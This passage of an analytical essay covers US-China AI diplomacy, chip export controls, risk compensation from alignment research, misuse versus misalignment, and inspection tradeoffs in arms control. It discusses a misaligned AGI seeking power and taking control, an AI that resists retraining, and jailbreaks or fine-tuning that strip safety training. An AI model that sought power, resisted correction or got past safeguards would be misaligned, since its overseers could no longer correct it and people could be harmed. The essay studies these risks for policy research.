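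In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted action against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. He predicted that these measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years, when he expects AI to matter most geopolitically. Yet he wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

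From an American point of view, chip export controls and an agreement with China fit together, because slowing down is less risky if China cannot overtake. Amodei told CBS News that the hardest dilemma was what to do if China did not slow down too. To Beijing, the same plan looks like a request to accept limits while a rival with nine times the computing power extends its lead.

On September 14, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt its global governance. Stan also quotes China's commerce ministry, which reportedly called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts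 Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The newspaper also complained that Amodei wanted to exclude China from the global governance of AI, which at least implies that China wants to be included.

Several Chinese experts made a more specific case in a Global Times report that People's Daily republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, called the argument contradictory because Amodei accepted that he needed China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, objected that Amodei had put safety, national security and commercial interests into a single framework. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese companies whose models anyone can download. A state newspaper chose these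 experts, but Xiang's objection rests on Amodei's plan itself, which would weaken China's position before asking for its cooperation.

Trump rejected the slowdown for the opposite reason. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) describes him as casting the campaign as a plot that benefits Beijing. Within three days, both he and Chinese state media had attacked the proposal, which the state media called a scheme against China. His opposition also meant that the US government never offered Amodei's third step, so Beijing was criticizing a chief executive's essay rather than refusing a deal.

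### The talks in Washington and Shenzhen

The two governments still talked despite the hostile words. They had already planned to discuss the risks of frontier AI in mid-September, and Trump received Xi Jinping, China's president, in Washington later that month. Afterwards each government published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

The White House announced on September 25 that the United States and China had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and had agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI, because Trump dislikes the usual name. China's State Council confirmed the same two commitments the next day and called the technology AI. Both texts schedule another exchange of views, by November in the American text and in November in the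 Chinese one. These commitments to talk and to warn each other do not limit either country's AI development or give either a right to inspect the other.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said that both were strongly interested in superintelligence. But Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

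The most specific result concerned weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes. If the agreement is only spoken, it can still influence behavior, but either side can later deny it or describe it differently.

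The United States tightened its restrictions on sales of AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, as BigGo Finance reported. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the leaders held hands and hugged briefly but left their disagreement over export controls unresolved.

### What Beijing's anger reveals

The September denunciations do not prove that export controls ruined a chance of agreement. Proving that would require knowing what Beijing would have accepted without the controls, and public anger is poor evidence of that.

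Chinese state media's attack on Amodei's plan is weak evidence that Beijing would reject limits on AI if the chip export controls were lifted, partly because state media attack nearly every American position on AI. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in Global Times on September 16, Qi (2026) quoted experts who said that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop shared the aim of containing China. Qi cited House Speaker Mike Johnson as an example of those who refused. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing would accept limits if the controls were lifted, and that state media would attack the plan with 90% probability if Beijing were secretly willing and 95% if it were not. Seeing the attack should lower the analyst's estimate only to 29%.

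China also has reasons to worry about AI. In September its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of six major risks, beginning with threats to the political system. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. AI agents acting without oversight would also rank very high among Beijing's concerns, according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). These fears could make China more willing to accept limits, but they could equally persuade it to catch up with the American models.

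Scott Singer, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks China's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects the state of its relations with America and may not last. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), he attributes the rejection partly to fierce opposition to American containment, but thinks China's position could change if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, the controls make agreement harder but don't rule it out.

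The dialogue announced in September doesn't rule out that the controls hinder an agreement either. China gives up almost nothing by talking, but limiting its AI development could mean giving up a great deal, so it might join talks even if American controls had made such limits unacceptable to it. The negotiations themselves would provide better evidence, such as Chinese officials offering limits on condition that the chip controls end.

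### What happened when Washington loosened the controls

If controls are a major obstacle to agreement, relaxing them should help. In January 2026 the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 processors to China. Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* reports that the new rules also covered a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, and that the administration later announced plans for a 25% tariff on AI chip exports.

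The dialogue and incident channel followed eight months later, which fits the idea that looser controls help. But Chinese state media were still accusing America of containment in September, and the leaders discussed guardrails days after the November tightening. Chip policy therefore seems to have had little effect on whether the countries would talk. It may have had more effect on what they would agree to, but this comparison can't show that because no one has offered serious limits under either policy.

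The comparison is weak evidence anyway, because too much else changed in 2026. The two countries were also negotiating over tariffs and farm products, and both became more alarmed about AI. The January policy was also an odd test of whether allowing chip sales reassures China. Some Americans had supported the sales because they would keep China dependent on American suppliers, and Chinese officials could see that. In 2025 Beijing had turned away Nvidia chips even while Washington was debating whether to allow them. Toner suspected that this might be a bargaining position, but it is also consistent with Beijing distrusting American chips even when it can buy them.

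### Controls as a term of a deal

Supporters of controls reply that pressure gives China a reason to bargain. Whether it does depends on what China must do to end the pressure. The table applies the invented payoffs from the earlier trust dilemma to China and assumes that controls lower its payoff by 1 whenever they are in force. The last column gives the lowest probability of American restraint at which China does at least as well by holding back as by racing.

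| | Both hold back | Only China holds back | Only China races | Both race | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Controls whatever China does | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Controls end if both hold back | 4 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Permanent controls make China worse off by the same amount whether it races or holds back, so they don't change how likely American restraint must be for holding back to be at least as good for China as racing. Let *p* be the probability of American restraint. If the controls end under an agreement, holding back gives China an average payoff of 4*p* − (1 − *p*), and racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is then at least as good when *p* ≥ 1/2.

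Suppose the controls also damage trust, so that China's estimate of the chance that the United States will show restraint falls from 75% to 60%. If the controls are permanent, this is below the two-thirds threshold and the agreement fails, but 60% is still enough if the controls would end under an agreement. The same controls can therefore undermine or support an agreement, depending on whether China believes that an agreement would end them.

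Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, reach a similar view through different reasoning. They argue that China will never accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the terms have to be mutual. They also want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get such a deal. Their proposal combines pressure with an outcome China could accept, whereas Amodei's measures are meant to widen the gap between the two countries.

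Chips would be easier to offer China in a deal than the machines that make them. American suppliers could deliver chips in installments to data centers open to inspectors, much as in Plan A, and stop if the inspectors found a violation. China would keep the chips it already had, but these would become outdated as newer ones appeared. The machines are riskier to offer because they would help China make its own chips, which would weaken later threats to cut off supplies.

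A deal of this kind requires inspections that can show whether China is complying, and Singer describes the science of verification as still in its infancy. The deal also conflicts with Amodei's main reason for the controls, because Washington cannot widen its lead over the next three to five years while giving up part of it for an agreement. Washington could keep the controls now and promise to ease them once inspections work, but China would then have to trust that promise from a government that allowed chip exports in January and tightened the rules again in November.

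## How progress on alignment can raise other risks

Seeking a lead or withholding chips can do harm because of how rivals react, but alignment research can raise risks even if researchers publish all of it and no rival objects. If this research makes AI look safer, developers may build it faster or use it more boldly, which cancels some of the safety gain. They would then have less reason to agree on limits. An AI that reliably follows instructions also helps people with bad intentions, so those taking the defense-first route have more threats to defend against.

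### When safer AI makes developers go faster

People often take more risks when each risky act becomes less dangerous. A driver with better brakes, for example, may follow the car in front more closely. Researchers call this risk compensation.

Suppose each unit of AI progress carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. While the risks are small, the yearly risk is roughly the risk per unit multiplied by the number of units developers make that year. If alignment researchers then halve the risk per unit to 5%, developers may respond by speeding up.

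| Hazard per unit of progress | Units of progress | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 2 | 10% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 12.5% |

Doubling progress cancels the gain from the research. At 1.5 units, developers have cancelled half of the gain, but the research still helps. At 2.5 units, the year is more dangerous than it would have been without the research. Larger gains take more progress to cancel, so if researchers cut the hazard by 90%, progress would have to increase tenfold.

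The example counts risk over a single year. If developers would reach the same final level of capability anyway, going faster would only make the risk arrive sooner, and halving the hazard would still halve the total. Going faster increases total risk if it makes each unit of progress more dangerous, perhaps by leaving less time for testing, or if it takes developers to levels of capability they would otherwise never have reached.

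Developers also respond only to the dangers they notice. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and argues that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while such a problem looks unsolved. Solving it can therefore lead them to deploy powerful AI sooner, while problems they cannot see remain. In the example, suppose that half of the original 10% hazard comes from visible problems and half from hidden ones. If researchers solve all the visible ones, leaders will see no hazard and might triple their progress, which would raise the risk to 15%. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe. This conclusion depends on leaders waiting for solutions. If they would deploy the AI anyway, solving a visible problem only reduces the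 risk.

### The Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, worked out when rival states would cancel safety gains in this way. In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a powerful new military technology successfully. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level after every round. In each round it can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology that its knowledge allows, or, if it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state that waits may reach the top level, where it can win without danger, but its rival may win first.

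The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives both states −1. The enmity *e* measures how bad it is for one state if the other wins. It lies between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Making the most powerful version safer lowers the risk each time a state uses it, but it can also lead a state to use it instead of waiting. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is a level ahead, and the leader's weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. Solving the model with the paper's numbers gives the results below. Where several outcomes are stable, the results are for the least dangerous one, as in the paper.

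| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, then use the weaker version if the state behind catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the other state waits; both use the most powerful version if they are level | 9% |
| 15% | Both use their most powerful versions immediately | 16% |
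| 6% | Both use their most powerful versions immediately | 6% |

When the most powerful version carries a 22% risk of disaster, neither state uses it. There is a 57% chance that the leader masters the technology before the other state catches up, in which case nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, both use the weaker version, with about a 9% chance of disaster. The overall risk is therefore 43% of 9%, or about 4%. When the risk from the most powerful version falls to 15%, the leader does better by using it at once, and its first attempt alone carries that 15% risk. Safety researchers who reduced the risk from 22% to 15% would therefore have quadrupled the overall danger. Even if they then reduced it to 6%, a disaster would still be more likely than when they started.

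States that are bitter enemies want to win so badly that they use the most powerful version of the technology even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer cannot tempt them to use a more powerful one. Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety gains are more likely to help in a race between such states, and that the gains must be larger to help in a race between milder rivals. In their model, reducing enmity never makes a disaster more likely.

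The model also predicts that a lagging state will gamble only if it has a strong reason to fear losing and technology good enough to give it a chance of winning. A state that is hopelessly behind or only mildly hostile tends to wait. Under certain assumptions about the risks and the pace of learning, the lagging state gambles when enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of its inferior technology exceeds a threshold. The leader may then hurry too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. If the lagging state catches up, the danger falls because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. But when enmity is milder or the inferior technology is poor, the danger rises as the gap closes.

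A lead is therefore most dangerous when the rival is hostile and close behind. Measures such as chip export controls could produce this situation if they made China more hostile but left it close to the frontier. The model cannot show whether they have.

Stafford and colleagues advise safety researchers to consider holding back small improvements until they add up to a large one, or to work on less powerful technology so that states choose it instead. In their example, armies that avoid fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes might field them after a partial improvement in safety. Their model assumes a fixed speed of research, so it covers states using technology more boldly but not developing it faster.

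### How much of the gain survives

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies whose research could cause a disaster that ends both companies' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each company keeps developing regardless of what the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops too, which resembles the trust dilemma. Alignment progress could therefore lower the risk enough that both companies would keep developing even if each trusted the other to stop.

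Some kinds of safety progress have the opposite effect, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, a safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced company is above the threshold. Companies can race at top speed, or they can avoid the risk by keeping pace with the threshold.

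Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, a company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), companies that start tied at the threshold will not keep pacing themselves. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, racing is no longer stable. Between the two cutoffs, companies may either pace themselves or race.

If α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.6, the companies might race or pace themselves. If researchers lower the hazard to 0.4, restraint can no longer last. If they instead leave the hazard at 0.6 and raise *g*, the speed of safety progress, to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing can no longer last. This is because a company that keeps to a fast-rising threshold gives up little growth, so it has less to gain from abandoning it.

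Containing the damage from models that nobody can align might lower λ, while learning to align more capable models sooner would raise *g*. The same research could do some of each. The result is still a reason to favor work that raises the level of capability developers can handle safely over work that only makes exceeding that level less dangerous.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which more safety work reduces the danger, but a race leaves most of it in place. Three companies race through the period in which AI takes over AI research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If each raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance falls to 53.6%. If they slow down together instead, it falls to 4.1%. Gan takes the assumed 75% from the AI Futures Project, and the other figures depend on it, so the comparison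 between the two remedies is more informative than the numbers themselves.

People may also be less sensitive to risk than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played as rival companies in an online game. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The more often players chose the unsafe option, the greater their chance of a setback, which would cost them all their earnings if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

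Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose the unsafe option significantly less often than those facing 60%. If developers behaved the same way, a safety advance would prompt little extra risk-taking and keep most of its benefit. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. When both players had just chosen safety, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). Players also risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI company could harm everyone.

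Evidence about real developers would have to show what slows them down. If a company is withholding a finished model until it passes its alignment tests, a better alignment method could lead to an immediate release, and risk compensation could be large. If a shortage of chips or money is causing the delay, better alignment would do little to speed up release. Records of why managers delayed or approved models would help distinguish these cases. Researchers could also compare models that a new safety method applies to with similar models that it doesn't, and check whether developers gave the safer ones more autonomy or tested them less.

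They would then need to know whether the extra progress outweighed the lower hazard, which is harder because nobody can measure the rate of catastrophes that have not happened. Rates of smaller incidents might be a rough substitute. Existing evidence is ambiguous. For example, the shorter testing periods that Miles Brundage observed could reflect better tests, greater haste or both.

### Postponing the first failure

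A more extreme argument against safety work does not depend on developers speeding up. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures may be like chalk for a rock climber who is certain to fall. The chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up, and it would be kinder to refuse her the chalk. Safety measures likewise make things worse if a disastrous failure is certain to happen eventually, failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and the measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.

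The philosophers consider three replies. Optimists expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Others want to limit the damage when AI fails. A third group points to what people might learn from the first failure, or to the benefits AI brings before then. The philosophers doubt that these replies succeed, partly because near-perfect safety depends on fallible people and devices, while doing great damage takes no precision.

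This argument depends mainly on the assumption that safety measures are certain to fail. Suppose that AI without safety measures is sure to cause a disaster with 10 units of harm, and that safety measures delay the disaster until it would cause 15. If the measures also have a 50% chance of preventing it altogether, the expected harm is 7.5. In this example, the measures reduce expected harm as long as the chance of prevention is above one in three. Assuming that failure is certain means assuming that nobody will ever solve alignment well enough, which supporters of the alignment-first route deny.

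### Obedient AI and malicious users

Successful alignment would create a risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that AGI would be dangerous whether or not its developers managed to align it. They assume that AGI would be far better than people at virtually all intellectual work, pursue goals and be able to overpower humanity. A misaligned AGI would probably seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and might take control away from people. An aligned AGI would do what its operators wanted, and they might want to dominate everyone else.

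Large-scale misuse of AI requires some degree of alignment. A would-be dictator cannot carry out a long, complicated plan with an AI that ignores instructions. Making AI more obedient therefore reduces the danger of a takeover by AI but increases the danger of deliberate misuse by people.

Some philosophers doubt that a misaligned AI would seek extreme power. They argue that a moderate amount might serve its goals just as well, or that its behavior might come from many separate habits rather than one overriding goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that more power is nearly always useful for an open-ended goal, such as maximizing pleasure, and that training could reward power-seeking habits because they work. They consider the argument credible but not proven.

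Alignment may lead to misuse, depending on whose wishes the AI follows. An AI that gave weight to everybody's interests would not help one group subjugate another. The degree of alignment also matters. An AI might be aligned enough not to take over but not enough to carry out a tyrant's plans, or it might be obedient enough to help with a single atrocity but still liable to escape control later. Elaborate misuse is also easier if the AI updates its goals whenever its operators change their minds than if it keeps the goals it started with. Whether better alignment increases misuse therefore depends on the techniques developers use and can't be determined from the definition of alignment.

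### Evidence from current alignment techniques

The most common alignment technique has people compare a model's answers and trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. In a variant called constitutional AI, an AI model does the comparing. Companies use both methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Training for harmlessness discourages misuse, but helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to anyone who gets past its safeguards. The methods also work for any set of preferences, including a criminal's. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced the variant, acknowledges that it makes "pernicious systems" easier to train.

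Another technique, representation engineering, alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. An engineer can use it to make the model either more honest or less honest.

How easily someone can misuse a model depends on their access to it. Ordinary users can try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Customers allowed to train the model further may be able to undo its safety training with very little data. The model's designers, and anyone else who has its weights, can change it however they like.

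These examples show that safeguards fail, but not that alignment makes misuse more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recognize this gap and try to fill it by arguing that a model without any alignment training would be too unpredictable to be much use to a criminal. This is plausible, but neither they nor the studies they cite on biological weapons measure it. Two experiments found that people with access to an AI model did not plan attacks significantly better than people who had only the internet. Company reports from 2025 found newer models more useful for such work, but greater capability alone may explain that.

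A direct test would have skilled testers attempt the same simulated harmful projects with several versions of one model, with and without each kind of alignment training. The testers should be allowed to retrain the models, since a determined criminal with the weights would do the same. If the unaligned version proved nearly as useful as the aligned ones, the tradeoff would be weak for models of that kind. If it failed mainly on long projects, the tradeoff would probably grow as people handed more work to AI agents.

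### Social measures that reduce both dangers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about laws and institutions than about technical fixes. Less competitive pressure would give developers more time to guard against both takeover and misuse. Independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, and rules requiring companies that rent out computing power to know their customers could also reduce either danger without increasing the other.

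These measures matter particularly for misuse, which depends on people's motives, their access to AI and other resources, and how closely anyone is watching them. Society would have little opportunity to respond to a sudden takeover by a sufficiently powerful AI, but more if the takeover were gradual, with competition leading people to hand over more and more decisions.

Some policies still involve a tradeoff. Government funding for alignment research would pay for techniques that malicious users might also want. Publishing a model's weights helps independent researchers study alignment and keeps a few companies from having the only powerful models, but it also lets anyone, including criminals, retrain the model. Companies also earn money by making models do what customers ask, so they may have a stronger financial incentive to make models obedient than to make them restrained.

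### Refusal, restricted access and correction

Training AI to refuse harmful orders might not prevent misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a highly capable AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, but training might instill that goal only partly. The AI could then follow complicated instructions well and still fail to refuse some harmful ones. Developers might also prefer an AI that does not second-guess them.

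A company can also limit who may instruct its AI. If it keeps the weights on its own computers, it can check customers' identities, monitor what they do and withdraw their access. This protects against ordinary criminals as long as nobody steals the weights. It does little to stop the company's own leaders, or a government that can coerce them, even though they are best placed to seize power with AI.

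An AI whose refusals even its designers could not override would prevent this misuse, but developers may give an AI bad values by mistake, and one that resisted all attempts to change its values would keep the bad ones. Safety researchers therefore often aim for corrigibility, which means that people can correct an AI after they have built it. However, anyone with the authority to correct an AI can also redirect it, so corrigibility makes misuse possible again.

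| How the AI behaves | If someone malicious is in charge | If its developers gave it bad values |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys all its users | It carries out the harmful order | Developers can correct it |
| Obeys only approved people | It is dangerous if that person has approval or has stolen access | Approved people can correct it |
| Refuses harmful orders but accepts retraining | It refuses until that person retrains it | Developers can correct it |
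| Refuses harmful orders and resists retraining | It keeps refusing | Nobody can easily correct it |

The possibilities for correction assume that the AI really does accept changes, which is itself something alignment researchers have to achieve.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest research that might ease the conflict. Robustness research is meant to keep a model's behavior stable on unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, which would make jailbreaks harder without making the model more obedient. But if the model had bad values from the start, it could also make them harder to change. AI control research develops monitoring and other restrictions that limit the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned, and some of these could also limit its users. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also want papers on new alignment techniques to include an assessment of how malicious people might use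 them. They do not recommend abandoning alignment, which could be worth pursuing even if it always increased misuse, as long as it reduced the danger of takeover by more.

The third design in the table comes closest to meeting both concerns, because an AI can refuse to help with a crime without resisting being switched off or retrained. However, anyone able to retrain the AI could make it serve harmful ends. To stop one person from doing this alone, a company could require several people from different organizations to approve any change to the AI's values. That would slow down urgent corrections, and it would fail if the approvers conspired or if a thief retrained a stolen copy.

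## Transparency needed for trust and secrecy needed for security

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would need evidence that the other was complying. But an inspector who can tell whether a data center is being used to train a forbidden model may also learn things that the data center's owner has good reason to hide. This is the transparency-security tradeoff, in which information that proves compliance can also expose a state to harm. Companies face a related problem when they let in outside evaluators, but states also have to worry about war.

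### What an inspector might learn

Suppose Chinese inspectors visit an American data center to check the size of its training runs. If the Pentagon also uses the building, they may learn how American forces use AI. They will probably see where the electricity and cooling water come in, which would help China plan an attack on the site. If they examine the training closely enough, they may also obtain research methods or even a model's weights.

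Leaked military secrets and target details do harm mainly if the two countries fight or prepare to. China could use leaked methods and weights immediately to build better models, even in peacetime. They can also spread further, because each extra copy gives thieves another place to steal them from. An inspection that leaked weights could therefore do as much damage as a theft.

The remedies also differ. A government can move military work to a separate building, and it can withhold code and weights from inspectors if they can judge compliance another way. A large data center is hard to hide from satellites, but the government can conceal the weak points inside.

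Some strategists see value in leaving AI projects exposed to rivals. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a world in which states keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, as in the standoff Hendrycks and colleagues describe. They think this standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and stop it before it gained a decisive advantage. Security would have to be weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage projects, yet strong enough to keep model weights away from terrorists. That is hard to arrange, because a criminal gang may find the same vulnerability that a foreign spy uses.

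### Coe and Vaynman's theory

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limits, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because letting inspectors go anywhere at any time would be dangerous. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because such access could remove that fear.

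Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. In each round, the monitor either proposes how to divide what they are disputing or takes costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms buildup. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the proposal. If it accepts, it can still try to arm in secret. The monitor is more likely to notice if the other state is open, but openness may also improve the monitor's prospects in a war or an arms race.

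In a deal without inspections, the monitor relies on its own spies and satellites. Let τ be the probability that it notices an attempt to arm. The other state has no reason to cheat when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here *k* is the cost of trying to arm, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given round, and *G* is how much better off the state would be after succeeding than after being punished. *S* is the value both sides save by avoiding conflict, which the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheating state expects to lose, either because arming succeeds and becomes obvious or because the monitor notices first. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

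If spies and satellites cannot make τ high enough, the states need inspections. But the monitor must not learn so much from them that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of monitoring is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to keep the monitored state safe.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can fail. Two states share a prize worth 100, and a deal gives each 50. The monitored state gets 90 if it arms undetected and 10 if the monitor catches it, so cheating yields 90 − 80τ on average, where τ is the probability of detection. The monitor can break the deal by attacking, which yields 30 + 24τ if inspections expose few secrets and 30 + 60τ if they expose many.

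| Chance of catching a cheat (τ) | Monitored state's payoff from cheating | Monitor's payoff from attacking, few secrets exposed | Monitor's payoff from attacking, many secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70 | 36 | 45 |
| 50% | 50 | 42 | 60 |
| 75% | 30 | 48 | 75 |
| 100% | 10 | 54 | 90 |

Each side keeps the deal if breaking it is worth no more than 50. The monitored state therefore complies when τ is at least 50%. If inspections expose few secrets, the monitor complies when τ is at most 83%, so any τ from 50% to 83% works. If they expose many, the monitor's limit falls to 33%, below the 50% needed for the monitored state to comply, so no level of inspection works. Dividing the prize differently doesn't help much, because giving the monitor a bigger share would make it less inclined to attack but leave the monitored state with less to lose by cheating.

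Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and even if detection were uncertain. This is encouraging for AI, because the temptation to build superintelligence in secret could be enormous. But the proof assumes that enough access would expose any cheating, which is reasonable for missiles and more doubtful for AI research that a small team might do on scattered chips.

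### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension, partly because Iraq had hidden so much before. To confirm it, inspectors would have needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which was in charge of hiding the weapons programs.

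The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces, the security office or similar sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

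Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the tradeoff Iraq would have accepted inspections and avoided the war, but the evidence doesn't quite support this. The covert campaign suggests that the US government wanted Saddam gone as well as disarmed, so proof of disarmament might not have prevented the war. Still, Iraq turned inspectors away when it had no forbidden weapons to hide. If China refused to open a data center, American officials could make the same mistake and infer that the center housed a secret project.

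Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could reveal serious cheating. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore did not provide for inspectors. By contrast, countries could quickly switch aircraft factories from civilian to military production and expand their armies through conscription. Limits on these forces would have required inspections like those the Allies had imposed on defeated Germany.

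Britain resisted such inspections because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had fallen. Its ministers feared that if the French saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", they would stop believing Britain's promise to defend them against Germany. A country might turn inspectors away for the same reason if it were further behind in AI than its allies or rivals believed.

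Cold War negotiators found a way around this tradeoff. In the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed intermediate-range missiles, whose mobile launchers could evade satellites by moving at night. The United States proposed inspections of nearly any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet spies.

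The 1987 treaty that eliminated these missiles used narrower inspections than those discussed in the earlier talks. For example, the American side had devised a sensor for a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had also come to think that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so they believed they had less to lose by allowing them.

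How severe the tradeoff between transparency and security looks depends partly on who is in power. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty caused by political change, such as a new leader, can create an opportunity for arms control. Governments that used to expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. This figure measures how important Coe and Vaynman's chosen cases are, not how much arming the tradeoff caused. Their evidence is strongest where documents show officials weighing what inspectors might see, as British and American officials did. It is weaker on whether those officials would have signed an agreement if inspections had been harmless.

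### Where AI falls

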